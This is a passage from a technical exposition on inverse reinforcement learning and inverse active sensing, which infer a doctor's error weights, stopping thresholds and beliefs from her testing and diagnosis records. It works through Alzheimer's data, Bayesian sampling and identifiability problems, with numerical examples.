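| Inverse reinforcement learning, test accuracy estimated jointly | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |

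The neural network predicted when the doctor would stop about as well as Interpole did, without describing her beliefs. So predicting stopping times well is little evidence that the analyst has found the right threshold. The method that estimates test accuracy before estimating the rewards adapts Jarrett and van der Schaar's inverse active sensing. It went wrong here because it modeled the doctor's beliefs as correct.

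Interpole had a large advantage in this comparison. Hüyük and colleagues generated the episodes from exactly the kind of agent that Interpole assumes, and gave the method the agent's true inverse temperature and starting belief. They fixed the starting belief because they had found that changing it could compensate for changes in the supposed accuracy of the test. The experiment shows that Interpole can find an agent's wrong belief about a test when the rest of its model is right, but a real doctor's starting belief may also be wrong.

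### Alzheimer's diagnosis

The real records came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that follows patients through visits six months apart. After filtering, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three visits each. At each visit the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. The model's beliefs were about whether the patient was functioning normally, had mild cognitive impairment or had dementia.

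Interpole predicted these decisions about as well as a neural network trained only to predict them. If we pick one visit with a scan and one without, Interpole assigns the higher probability of a scan to the visit that had one 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the network and 51% and 54% for two versions of inverse reinforcement learning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Making the model interpretable therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but neither Interpole nor the network did much better than guessing.

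Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted model to look for questionable decisions. They called a diagnosis belated if the doctor skipped a scan that was likely under the model and a later scan led to a belief of at least 90% in one diagnosis. This applied to 6.5% of patients. They called a scan uninformative if no possible result would have changed the belief much. This applied to 19% of scans overall and 26% among patients with signs of impairment at their first visit.

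I would treat these as lists of cases to review rather than counts of mistakes. When a model predicts scans only a little better than chance, many of its disagreements with a doctor will be the model's errors. One of the nine clinicians Hüyük and colleagues surveyed also objected that international guidelines recommend MRI mainly to rule out other causes, such as those needing surgery. A scan that ruled out a tumour could be very useful without changing the model's beliefs about dementia.

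*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) reran Interpole on almost the same patients and got 44%, much worse than the 60% Hüyük and colleagues reported. Its own method, which describes the doctor's policy as a decision tree that changes with the patient's history, scored 62%. The gap between the two Interpole results is as large as most of the differences between methods in either paper, so I would not put much weight on the rankings. The trees did give a similar estimate of late investigations, 6.7% of patients.

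Pace and colleagues also argue that Interpole cannot represent a sensible policy of scanning patients with mild impairment often and the other two groups rarely, but this seems too strong. The possible beliefs form a triangle, and a single straight boundary can cut off the corner for mild impairment. The boundary they fitted did not do this. Interpole does have this kind of limitation in other cases. If an analyst recorded only whether our doctor tested or stopped, Interpole's one point for each action could not describe stopping at both low and high probabilities of infection.

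Their simulated example is more damaging. The simulated doctor treats anyone with a positive result in the last three visits, and the data include ten irrelevant measurements. On the same measure of prediction, Interpole scored 84% and the tree 99%. The doctor's rule depends on how recent a result is, so she may have no belief threshold for the analyst to find.

### What a boundary leaves out, and what a weight leaves out

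Suppose a hospital learns only that the doctor diagnoses the infection once she is 80% sure. It can predict her decisions while conditions stay the same, compare her with colleagues, and identify the patient she diagnosed when only 55% sure. But it cannot predict what she will do when the price of a test changes.

Suppose the hospital learns instead that she minds a missed infection three times as much as a false alarm. The hospital can compare this priority with medical opinion. But it can't infer from the priority alone when she will stop testing, because that also depends on the costs and accuracy of the tests and on how she plans.

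Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians whether a picture of the decision boundary or a table of rewards better expressed the idea that doctors order fewer scans for patients who seem more normal. Seven preferred the picture. The table gave ordering a scan a reward of 0.475 for mild impairment and 0.037 for dementia, which is not easy to interpret. But the question was also about what doctors do, which a boundary shows directly. The clinicians might have answered differently if asked about what doctors were trying to achieve.

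The hospital may also have its own view of how much a missed infection should count. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the analyst then fix the weights at the hospital's values and estimate other things about the doctor, such as how consistently she pursues those values and whether her beliefs are too optimistic.

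## How the analyst computes a posterior over weights and thresholds

The analyst uses the same procedure to estimate an agent's parameters whether the agent plans optimally or stops at her own thresholds. In inverse active sensing, each candidate description of the doctor specifies the kind of agent she is, her weights or thresholds, and her inverse temperature ρ. The analyst scores each candidate by how probable it makes the recorded choices.

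### From a record to a posterior

The analyst first replays each episode to find out what the doctor believed at each choice. In the earlier example of a patient who might deteriorate during a test, a positive result raised the doctor's belief in infection from 20% to 45%. A second positive result raises it to 73%, but an analyst who overlooked the risk of deterioration would calculate 80%. These beliefs are the same for every candidate set of weights and thresholds, because they depend only on the record and on the properties of the tests and the disease.

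For each candidate, the analyst then computes the expected loss of every option at every belief in the record. This calculation uses Bellman's equation for an optimal doctor and the one-step score for a greedy one. Softmax turns these losses into choice probabilities.

Jarrett and van der Schaar multiply the probabilities of all the choices the doctor actually made, over every step of every episode, and weight the result by the prior:

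posterior of a candidate ∝ P(kind of agent) × P(weights or thresholds given the kind) × P(ρ) × the product of its probabilities for the observed choices

Episodes that end in a missed deadline count too. Their last choice is the test during which the patient deteriorated.

### Why the task's own probabilities cancel

The formula leaves out the probabilities of each test result and of the patient staying stable, which the full probability of a record would include. At a belief of 20%, for example, a positive result has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if deterioration is impossible. The doctor's priorities don't affect the blood sample, so the 0.32 multiplies every candidate's score equally and cancels when the analyst rescales the scores to sum to one. For the same reason, a patient's deterioration is not in itself evidence about the doctor's weights, although the doctor's decision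 to order one more test just beforehand is.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same cancellation in inverse reinforcement learning, where the environment's probabilities of moving from one state to the next drop out.

The analyst still needs to know the reliability of the tests and the deadline risks, both to replay the doctor's beliefs and to work out what a further test was worth. She also needs the price of each test and the doctor's starting belief about each patient. Jarrett and van der Schaar assume that all of this is known or estimated beforehand. For starting beliefs, they suggest existing medical risk models, such as the Gail model for breast cancer and the Tammemägi model for lung cancer, which use factors such as age, smoking and family history.

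They leave estimating unknown features of the task together with the preferences to future work, and warn that it could become complex when there are many such features. Joint estimation would also undo the cancellation. If two candidates differ in how often the test is right, a positive result has a different probability under each, and the analyst has to keep those probabilities in the calculation.

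### Three patients

Suppose the analyst is comparing two candidate sets of accuracy weights for an optimal doctor. The first gives 0.25 to "no infection" and 0.75 to "infection", so missing an infection is three times as bad as a false alarm. The second gives 0.5 to each. The analyst assigns both candidates equal prior probability and sets ρ to 10, the value Jarrett and van der Schaar use for their simulated agents. To keep the arithmetic short, this example covers only the answer the doctor gives once she has stopped testing.

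Her first patient has a 60% chance of having no infection, and she names the infection. Under the unequal weights, this answer has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, against 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 for "no infection". Softmax gives this answer a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × 0.15)), or 0.82. Under the equal weights, the losses are 0.30 and 0.20, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10 × 0.10)), or 0.27. The likelihood ratio is 0.82 ÷ 0.27 = 3.04, which raises the probability of the unequal weights from 0.5 to 3.04 ÷ 4.04 = 0.75.

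| Belief in "no infection" | Answer given | Probability under unequal weights | Probability under equal weights | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | infection | 0.82 | 0.27 | 3.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | no infection | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | infection | 0.62 | 0.12 | 5.22 | 0.93 |

The full method also uses the fact that she stopped testing. Suppose that with the first patient she had no deadline and could have ordered another test that is right 80% of the time and adds 0.03 to her loss. Solving Bellman's equation gives testing an expected loss of 0.106 under the unequal weights and 0.113 under the equal ones, so testing was her best option under both candidates, even though she stopped. With three options in the softmax formula, the probability of naming the infection is 36% under the unequal weights and 10% under the equal ones. The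 likelihood ratio rises to 3.66 because she was more likely to stop under the unequal weights (44%) than under the equal ones (37%).

### Why choices near the threshold teach most

The two candidates switch to "no infection" at different beliefs, 75% under the unequal weights and 50% under the equal ones. At beliefs of 60% and 70% they favour opposite answers, so the doctor's answers for those two patients moved the posterior a lot. At 90% they favour the same answer, so the doctor's answer barely changed the posterior.

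Decisions further from the threshold provide almost no evidence. If the doctor is 99% sure that a patient is infected and names the infection, the likelihood ratio is 1.007. A hundred such diagnoses together would be weaker evidence than the single diagnosis at 60%.

The softmax formula explains this more generally. With two options, the choice probability changes with the gap between their losses at a rate of ρ × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of them. This rate is largest at the threshold, where P is 0.5. With ρ = 10, widening the gap by 0.01 changes the probability by 2.5 percentage points at the threshold, but by only 0.2 points where P is already 0.98. A small difference in the doctor's weights therefore has almost no effect on her choices except near the threshold.

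A surprising answer far from the threshold can also be strong evidence. If the doctor had named the infection when she was 90% sure there was none, the likelihood ratio would have been about 10. But even under the unequal weights, she would name it for only 18% of such patients.

### The single best estimate

With hundreds of episodes, the product of probabilities becomes too small to handle comfortably. A thousand choices with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 10^−301, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The usual remedy is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

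log posterior = log P(kind) + log P(weights or thresholds given the kind) + log P(ρ) + Σ over choices [−ρ × loss of the chosen option − log Σ over options exp(−ρ × loss of the option)] + a constant

In the three-patient example, the terms for the choices add up to −0.88 for the unequal weights and −3.46 for the equal ones. The difference of 2.58 corresponds to odds of 13.2 to 1, which is the probability of 0.93 in the table.

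Jarrett and van der Schaar's printed version of this formula has minus signs in front of the log priors for the weights and for ρ. These look like a misprint, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. With minus signs, the formula would favor weights that the analyst had thought improbable. The minus signs don't affect their simulations, which use uniform priors, so both terms are constant.

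The candidate with the highest log posterior is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. An analyst can search for it with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the log posterior fastest. These methods require the optimal doctor's losses to change smoothly with her weights, and they nearly do. For any fixed plan, the expected loss is linear in each weight, with a slope equal to the average amount of that penalty the plan incurs. With the first patient and the unequal weights, the best plan uses 1.86 tests on average, so if each test added 0.04 to the loss instead of 0.03, the lowest expected loss would rise by about 0.019. Once a test adds more than about 0.047, a plan with a single test is better and the slope drops to 1. The graph of the lowest expected loss against a weight is therefore made of straight segments, with corners where the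 best plan changes. Jarrett and van der Schaar prove that, with smooth priors, the posterior has a gradient almost everywhere.

The suggested method for comparing kinds of agent is to find the best estimate for each kind and then compare these estimates, taking into account the prior probability of each kind. This is convenient, but it compares the peaks of the posteriors rather than their totals. If the priors are flat, a kind of agent with more adjustable parameters can score higher because one finely tuned setting fits well, even if most of its settings fit badly.

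### The random-walk sampler

The analyst can't tell from a single estimate which other weights would explain the record almost as well. Jarrett and van der Schaar expect that such weights will nearly always exist, and they want the whole posterior distribution because their aim is to understand the doctor rather than to copy her. They approximate it with a random walk, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

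The sampler walks over a grid where each weight is a multiple of 0.05 between 0 and 1, and ρ takes roughly evenly spaced values on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. Capping the weights at 1 excludes no behaviour, because a larger ρ has the same effect as larger weights. At each step, the sampler picks a neighbouring point at random and divides that point's posterior by the current point's. It moves if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it counts the current point again.

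A grid with only the two candidates from the example shows why this works. The sampler always accepts a move from the equal weights to the unequal ones, and accepts a move back once in 13.2 attempts on average. In the long run, it spends 13.2 times as long at the unequal weights as at the equal ones, or 93% of its time, which is the unequal weights' posterior probability. The sampler doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one, because it cancels in the ratio of the two posterior probabilities.

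Jarrett and van der Schaar discard the first 300 samples, which depend on where the walk began, and keep the next 1,000. These carry less information than 1,000 independent samples because each is either identical to the one before it or a neighbour of it. If each move changes one weight by one step, a weight needs at least 20 accepted moves to cross its full range. Under some assumptions, the number of steps a walk of this kind needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

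The grid's spacing also limits the ratio between any two positive weights. With steps of 0.05, one can be at most 20 times the other. If the estimates cluster at opposite edges of the grid, Jarrett and van der Schaar recommend a finer grid, such as one with steps of 0.01, which allows ratios of up to 100.

### The cost of solving the agent's problem again

The slow part of the walk is calculating the losses at each proposed point. The losses from the final answers take a line of arithmetic, but the loss from a test depends on everything the doctor might do afterwards. Her best plan may change with the weights, so the sampler solves her whole decision problem again for every proposal, including the ones it rejects. With 300 discarded samples and 1,000 retained ones, it solves the problem about 1,300 times.

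An analyst can avoid some of this work. A proposal that changes only ρ leaves the losses unchanged, and she can store the solutions for weights the walk has already visited. But she can compute the solutions for all possible weights in advance only in small problems. Two accuracy weights, two deadline weights and one cost weight, with 21 possible values each, already make about 4 million combinations.

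Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 algorithm, the first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has the same drawback. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids it by proposing values instead of preferences. The analyst can then compute the preferences by subtraction, without the planning needed to compute values from preferences. In the example, if the analyst proposes that testing the first patient has an expected loss of 0.106, and that the lowest loss after the test will average 0.076, the loss from the test itself must be 0.03.

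Bajgar and colleagues use the same shortcut but replace the random walk with a faster approximation that fits a bell-shaped distribution. In 100 small simulated worlds, their 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. The shortcut suits problems in which every situation may have its own reward. A test should carry the same penalty for the doctor at every belief, but values proposed freely at different beliefs would usually imply different penalties, so an analyst would have to require the penalties to be equal.

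### One solver for many costs

The analyst can also reduce computation by solving the agent's problem once for a whole range of parameters. Straub and colleagues do this for tasks with continuous actions. They train a neural network in advance on many parameter settings, then use it during inference in place of the agent's solution. The resulting posteriors closely match the exact ones when an exact solution exists.

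*CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026) applies the idea to stopping problems. The network receives the current state of the evidence, the time, the number of observations still available and the cost of each, and it predicts the expected loss after one more observation. Training works backwards from the deadline. With one observation left, the target is the loss from deciding straight after it. With two left, the target is the smaller of the loss from deciding after the next observation and the network's own prediction of the loss from taking the last one too. Because the training examples cover randomly drawn costs, the trained network can also predict losses for costs that were not in those examples.

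Yu also proves that the lowest expected loss never falls as the cost of an observation rises, and that it rises more and more slowly, as in the example where the slope fell from 1.86 to 1. The network's design guarantees both properties. A comparable network without the guarantee did marginally better at the task, but its predictions fell as the cost rose in 7% of the places Yu checked. This would be a serious fault for an analyst, who could wrongly conclude that a doctor orders many tests because they are expensive.

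The main test used recordings of engine noise from two classes. At six combinations of cost and deadline that were not in its training data, the network's total of error risk and observation costs was on average 16% lower than that of solvers fitted separately to each combination. The network performed about as well as fixed thresholds tuned for each combination, scoring 0.131 against 0.129 for the thresholds. Training the network took 18 seconds, while fitting the six separate solvers took about 53 minutes. At that pace, fitting separate solvers for the 1,300 solutions in a random walk would take eight days.

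Yu does not use the solver to infer preferences, and the solver would need extending before it could replace the one in inverse active sensing. It handles a single kind of observation at a constant cost. That is enough for an agent choosing between two answers with equal accuracy weights, because dividing all her losses by the accuracy weight leaves the same problem with a different cost. The solver would also have to take unequal accuracy weights, deadline penalties and a choice of tests as inputs. Errors in the network would pass into the posterior, and they would matter most near the threshold, where small differences in loss have the largest effect on the predicted choices.

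### Learning from stopped episodes alone

*DO-IQS* (Kuchko, 2025) addresses the need to know the task's probabilities in advance by learning a model of how the state changes from one step to the next. From a record of episodes that an expert stopped, the method learns this model together with the values of stopping and continuing in each state and the rewards that build up while the expert continues. Stopping is right wherever its estimated value is at least that of continuing. Kuchko focuses on recovering this stopping region because it is unique, whereas more than one set of rewards can explain it.

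The most informative choices about a boundary are also scarce. Each episode contains many decisions to continue but only one to stop, so 100 episodes of 50 steps contain 4,900 decisions to continue and 100 to stop. Few episodes may reach some parts of the boundary. Kuchko addresses this by adding artificial stopping points near real ones, with less weight on those further away. This assumes that neighbouring states call for the same decision, which is least safe to assume at the boundary.

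In a simulation with 100 randomly wandering paths, the full method was only marginally better than simpler versions when the expert's decision to stop depended on the current state alone, but noticeably better when it also depended on the rewards accumulated along the way. Results were mixed on real maintenance data, where the task was to stop machines shortly before they failed. For one of the two datasets, on aircraft engines, Kuchko omits the full method's results because the method performed poorly there.

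The method would also have trouble with the doctor's decisions, because its model of change predicts a single next state rather than a range of possibilities. If the doctor's belief in infection is 40%, a test will move it to 73% or to 14%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 40% again. A model that predicted only this average would make every test look useless, and the analyst would have to explain the doctor's testing by supposing that she valued testing for its own sake. The method also returns a single estimate of the stopping region without probabilities, so the analyst cannot tell how strongly the record supports that region over another.

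## Different preferences that produce the same behaviour

A longer record helps the posterior distinguish between candidates only if they predict different choices. If two candidates give every choice the same probability, no number of patients will change the odds between them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Several quantities in inverse active sensing are not identifiable without a further assumption. We can find them by looking for parameter changes that cancel out, leaving the choice probabilities unchanged.

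Jarrett and van der Schaar write that they "embrace non-identifiability", which is reasonable when the posterior is wide because few of the patients were informative. But when changes in two parameters cancel exactly, different combinations of their values produce the same decisions. The width of the posterior across those combinations then comes entirely from the analyst's prior, so a different prior would have given a different range.

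### Weights and noise

The softmax formula contains the weights only in the product ρ × expected loss. Because expected losses are linear in the weights, doubling all the weights doubles every expected loss without changing which plan is best. Halving ρ at the same time keeps every product, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged.

In the three-patient example, the doctor had accuracy weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a ρ of 10. Her two answers for the first patient had expected losses of 0.15 and 0.30, and she named the infection with a probability of 82%. Doubling the weights to 0.5 and 1.5 and halving ρ to 5 would double the losses to 0.30 and 0.60 but leave the probability at 82%.

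Jarrett and van der Schaar cap the weights at 1, which removes many of these duplicates but not all. If a candidate's weights are all 0.5 or 1 and its ρ is 10, their grid also contains a duplicate with weights of 0.05 or 0.1 and a ρ of 100.

To remove the remaining ambiguity, the analyst has to fix one number. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the noise to 1 and measures rewards in those units. An analyst who wants to measure rewards in dollars can set the cost weight to 1 instead. The ratios between one doctor's weights are the same on any scale, so it is safe to say that a missed infection counts three times as much to her as a false alarm. Comparisons between doctors are less safe. If the noise is fixed at 1 and one doctor's weights are all twice her colleague's, she may care twice as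 much or may just be more consistent. When the cost weight is fixed at 1, larger accuracy weights may mean that a doctor fears errors more or that she cares less about the hospital's money.

### Skill and fear of error

For an agent who receives a steady stream of evidence about two answers, the optimal threshold determines only the combination wk ÷ c, where w is the penalty for an error, k the information rate and c the cost of time. A threshold of 95% implies a value of 24.8. These three doctors all have that value, so all of them stop at 95% and are wrong 5% of the time:

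| Doctor | Information rate, per hour | Penalty for an error | Cost of an hour | Mean time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | $2,480 | $100 | 2.65 hours |
| Skilled | 2 | $1,240 | $100 | 1.32 hours |
| Unhurried | 1 | $1,240 | $50 | 2.65 hours |

An analyst who sees only the diagnoses can't tell the three doctors apart. If she also sees the decision times, she can identify the skilled doctor, because the error rate gives the threshold and the mean time then gives k. This assumes that the doctors spend all of the recorded time gathering evidence. If the skilled doctor's recorded time also included 1.3 hours of paperwork per patient, the average would match that of the other two.

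The careful doctor and the unhurried one behave identically, because multiplying w and c by the same number doesn't change what an optimal agent does. To tell the two doctors apart, the analyst needs outside knowledge of how much each values an hour.

In the model with separate tests, Jarrett and van der Schaar avoid the question of skill by assuming that the accuracy of each test is known. This assumption suits a laboratory result better than a scan, which one doctor may read more accurately than another.

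### Starting beliefs and error weights

The doctor names the answer with the largest product of accuracy weight and belief. Her belief is itself proportional to her prior times the likelihood of the results, so she says "infection" when

(weight ratio) × (prior odds of infection) × (likelihood ratio of the results) > 1

where the weight ratio is the weight on a missed infection divided by the weight on a false alarm. The first two factors enter only as a product. A doctor who starts at even odds and minds a missed infection three times as much as a false alarm will say "infection" whenever the likelihood ratio is above one third. So will a doctor who minds the two errors equally but starts at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of infection.

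One might expect their testing to give them away, and it may not. Give the first doctor weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a prior of 50%, and the second weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a prior of 75%. Both use the test that is right 80% of the time, each test adds 0.03 to the loss, there is no deadline, and neither doctor makes random errors. Solving Bellman's equation for each gives the same plan:

| Results so far | First doctor's belief in infection | Second doctor's belief in infection | What both do |
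|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | Test |
| One positive | 80% | 92% | Say "infection" |
| One negative | 20% | 43% | Test |
| Two negatives | 6% | 16% | Say "no infection" |

The two doctors' decisions match partly by luck. Averaged over patients, each doctor's expected loss from errors is the sum, over the two conditions, of prior × accuracy weight × error rate. The products of prior and weight are the same for both doctors, because 0.5 × 0.75 equals 0.75 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.25 equals 0.25 × 0.5. But each test adds the same loss whether or not the patient is infected, so only the prior multiplies it, and the two doctors weigh the tests they expect to run on infected and healthy patients differently. If each test added 0.025 instead of 0.03, the second doctor would order a third test after two negatives and the first would still stop.

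Jarrett and van der Schaar remove the confound by assuming that the starting belief is known. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the second doctor's prior is 50% will mistake her expectation of more infections for a strong aversion to missing one.

The same ambiguity arises when the answer is a number. Suppose a radiologist's measurements of tumours are 1 mm too large on average. She may believe that large tumours are common (her prior), or she may mind underestimates more than overestimates (her loss function). Straub and colleagues study this confusion between priors and loss functions in movement tasks. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, find that if the loss function is known, the analyst can recover both the prior and how the observer encodes what she sees. If it is unknown, the prior and the loss function can be systematically confounded,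 but responses at several levels of noise separate them. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* is also less pessimistic than much earlier research.

In the radiologist's case, varying the noise can help show whether her bias comes from a prior or from her loss. When the noise is small, a prior shifts her estimate by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the noise. If her loss grows in proportion to the size of the error, but more steeply for underestimates, the resulting shift is proportional to the noise. A scanner with half the noise would cut her 1 mm bias to about 0.25 mm if it came from the prior and to about 0.5 mm if it came from the loss.

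This remedy does not work for the doctor's yes-or-no answer. A less accurate test produces weaker likelihood ratios, but both doctors still compare them with the same threshold of one third.

### The greedy agent's costs and thresholds

A greedy look-ahead agent scores a test as η_c × c + g + the expected loss if she has to decide one step later, where c is now the price of the test and g is her threshold term. If there is only one test and its price never changes, the first two terms always add up to the same number. At a price of 1, a cost weight of 0.03 with a g of −0.01 gives 0.02, and so does a cost weight of 0.02 with a g of 0. The analyst therefore can't tell from her decisions whether she is reluctant to stop testing or puts less weight on the price.

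A second test with a different price separates the two, if the same cost weight applies to both. Suppose two laboratories run the same test at prices of 1 and 3. Both scores contain g, so it cancels when the doctor chooses between laboratories, and the scores differ by η_c × 2. With a ρ of 10 and a cost weight of 0.03, she uses the cheaper laboratory e^0.6 = 1.82 times as often as the dearer one. With a cost weight of 0.02, the figure is e^0.4 = 1.49. Having learned the cost weight from these choices, the analyst can work out g from the choices between testing and stopping. (She can estimate ρ as well, from how sharply the doctor's choices change with her belief, because the penalty for a wrong answer is fixed beforehand.)

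However, Jarrett and van der Schaar's general loss function gives each test its own cost weight, which brings back the confound. Two tests give two sums, but the analyst has to find three unknowns, the two cost weights and g. Lowering g by 0.01 and raising each weighted cost by 0.01 leaves both scores unchanged. Ten tests have the same problem, because they give ten sums for eleven unknowns.

This affects one use that Jarrett and van der Schaar propose, detecting prescription bias by looking for unequal cost weights. A greedy doctor with a weight of 0.03 on both tests and a g of −0.01 has sums of 0.02 and 0.08 at prices of 1 and 3. An analyst who leaves out the threshold term will infer weights of 0.02 and 0.027, and will wrongly report a bias towards the cheaper test. If the two tests had the same price, g would shift both inferred weights equally and no false bias would appear.

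Observed decisions may also fail to separate the deadline weight from the weighted cost, because both can enter the same sum. If a test carries the same risk r of deterioration for every disease, and the doctor minds every missed deadline equally, the test adds r × η_b to her expected loss at every belief. With r at 1%, a deadline weight of 1 and a weighted cost of 0.03 add up to 0.04, as do a deadline weight of 2 and a weighted cost of 0.02. This holds for both the optimal and the greedy doctor. An analyst can separate the deadline weight from the weighted cost only if the risk varies between tests or between diseases.

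### Any stopping boundary can be optimal

So far the cost of continuing has been the same at every step. But a doctor may find the third hour of a case more tiresome than the first, or become less impatient once she has cancelled her next appointment. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) ask what an analyst can learn if the cost may vary with time in any way. They study an agent who watches noisy evidence about two options and stops when the evidence for one leads by enough. Her boundary is the lead at which she stops, as a function of time. They prove that any finite boundary is optimal for some cost of time.

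The proof constructs the cost backwards from the last moment at which the agent may stop, as the doctor example illustrates. Suppose that either kind of error carries a loss of 1, the test is right 80% of the time and she may run at most two tests. Before the last test, let p be her belief in the likelier answer, between 50% and 80%. If she runs the test, she will follow its result and be wrong 20% of the time, so the test lowers her expected loss from 1 − p to 0.2, a gain of 0.8 − p. For her to stop at 70%, the last test must have a cost of 0.10, equal to the gain at that belief. She is then indifferent at 70%, stops above it because the gain is smaller than the cost, and tests below it because the gain is larger.

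To get a threshold of 60% at the first test, the analyst can set the cost of that test at 0.20. From 60%, the test would take the doctor to 86%, or to 73% in favour of the other answer, and she would stop in either case. Her expected loss would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, a reduction equal to the cost. A doctor whose threshold rises from 60% to 70% is therefore behaving optimally if testing costs her 0.20 at first and 0.10 later. A threshold that falls from 70% to 60% would also be optimal if the costs were 0.10 and then 0.20.

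With more steps, the cost at each step is again set equal to what an agent exactly on the boundary expects to gain by continuing, given the costs already set for later steps. This works because the gain from waiting shrinks as the lead grows, so if stopping is right at some lead, it is right at every larger one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove this both for an agent who knows how much better the better option is and for one who has to learn it. Their proof allows stopping only at a finite set of times, though they expect the result to hold in continuous time.

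The theorem makes it harder to call anyone's threshold suboptimal. In the experiments of *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), some participants used thresholds above the optimum on easy trials and others used thresholds below it. That optimum assumed a value of time set by the task's design. The paper acknowledges that participants may put their own value on time, and by the theorem any threshold they used would be optimal for some value of time.

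A model that assumes a constant cost can also be wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that when evidence follows the drift-diffusion model, late decisions are more accurate than early ones if the decision boundary rises over time, less accurate if it falls and equally accurate if it is flat. With a constant cost, the boundary is flat if the agent knows how much better the better option is. If she has to learn this, she becomes more willing to stop as time passes, like Drugowitsch's agent when difficulty is unknown, and her late choices are less accurate on average if her prior is correct. Late choices that were more accurate than early ones in comparable decisions would therefore contradict both versions of the constant-cost model.

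Swensson (1972) and Luce (1986) reported that slower decisions were more accurate when people had an incentive to be fast, and less accurate under normal conditions. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may stop at random moments, so those who stop later have gathered more evidence. An optimal agent whose costs fall over time could also produce this pattern. Accuracy and timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the analyst has to judge whether the required costs are plausible.

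A constant cost also lets the analyst separate it from other parameters. For the agent who is learning how good each option is, Fudenberg and colleagues give an approximate boundary that agrees well with their numerical solutions. In units where the noise in the evidence is 1, it is

boundary at time t ≈ 1 ÷ (2c × (1/σ² + t))

where σ² is the variance of her prior, a measure of how unsure she is at the start about each option's value. An agent with c = 0.05 and σ² = 1 starts with a boundary of 10, as does an agent with c = 0.10 and σ² = 2. After one unit of time the first agent's boundary has fallen to 5 and the second's to 3.3. In general, 1 ÷ boundary rises in a straight line with slope 2c, so the analyst can read the cost from the slope and the prior variance from the starting point. If the cost could vary freely, the slope would reveal neither.

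The inference depends as much on the assumption about evidence as on the one about cost. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if the evidence may follow any process, a flat boundary fits every possible record of choices and decision times, because the agent's evidence could stay at zero until she decides and then jump to the boundary.

### Choices reveal only differences

Economists met these problems in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a forward-looking agent repeatedly picks from a short list of actions. The agent's choices look random to the analyst because something the analyst does not record, such as how pale the patient looks, makes one action more attractive that day. Under the standard assumption about these unrecorded influences, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the model is the same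 as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no private information but values some randomness in her own behaviour. No record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. An unusual choice by the doctor may therefore be a sensible response to something she saw, even though the analyst's formula treats it as noise.

Adding the same number to the value of every option doesn't change the choice probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor. The cautious doctor orders a test 73% of the time and names the infection 27% of the time, which shows only that testing is better by ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1, in units where ρ is 1. Her losses could be 2 for testing and 3 for naming the infection, or 102 and 103.

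When the agent plans ahead, the freedom is larger. As van der Laan and colleagues set out, the analyst can choose any function h of the agent's situation and replace the reward for each action with

old reward + h(situation now) − γ × average of h(situation after the action)

where γ is the discount factor, which they treat as known. The agent collects h in each situation and pays for the next one in advance. Over a whole history everything cancels except the h of her starting situation, which she cannot affect, so her choices do not change. The converse is also true: every reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form.

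For the doctor without a deadline or discounting, let h be 0.5 times her belief in infection. A test leaves her belief unchanged on average, so its reward stays the same. When the patient is infected, the reward for every final answer rises by 0.5. A doctor who loses 0.75 by missing an infection therefore behaves exactly like one who loses 0.25 by missing it and gains 0.5 by catching it. An accuracy weight measures the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Jarrett and van der Schaar's loss function sets the loss from a correct answer to zero, and we cannot test that choice by observing behaviour.

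Another member of the same family sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. With these rewards, the value of the future is zero in every situation, so an agent who never looked ahead would behave like the planner. The two would behave differently if the rules changed. At a belief of 50%, the optimal doctor in the earlier example prefers to test only because a further test may follow. If the hospital allowed only one more test per patient, she would lean towards naming the infection at once, while the agent who never looks ahead would keep testing as often as before.

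Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a problem that economics and inverse reinforcement learning share but approach with different aims. Economists mainly want to predict behaviour under new conditions. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Researchers therefore estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and computed how drivers would respond to other rates. In inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is more often to train a machine from an expert's demonstrations.

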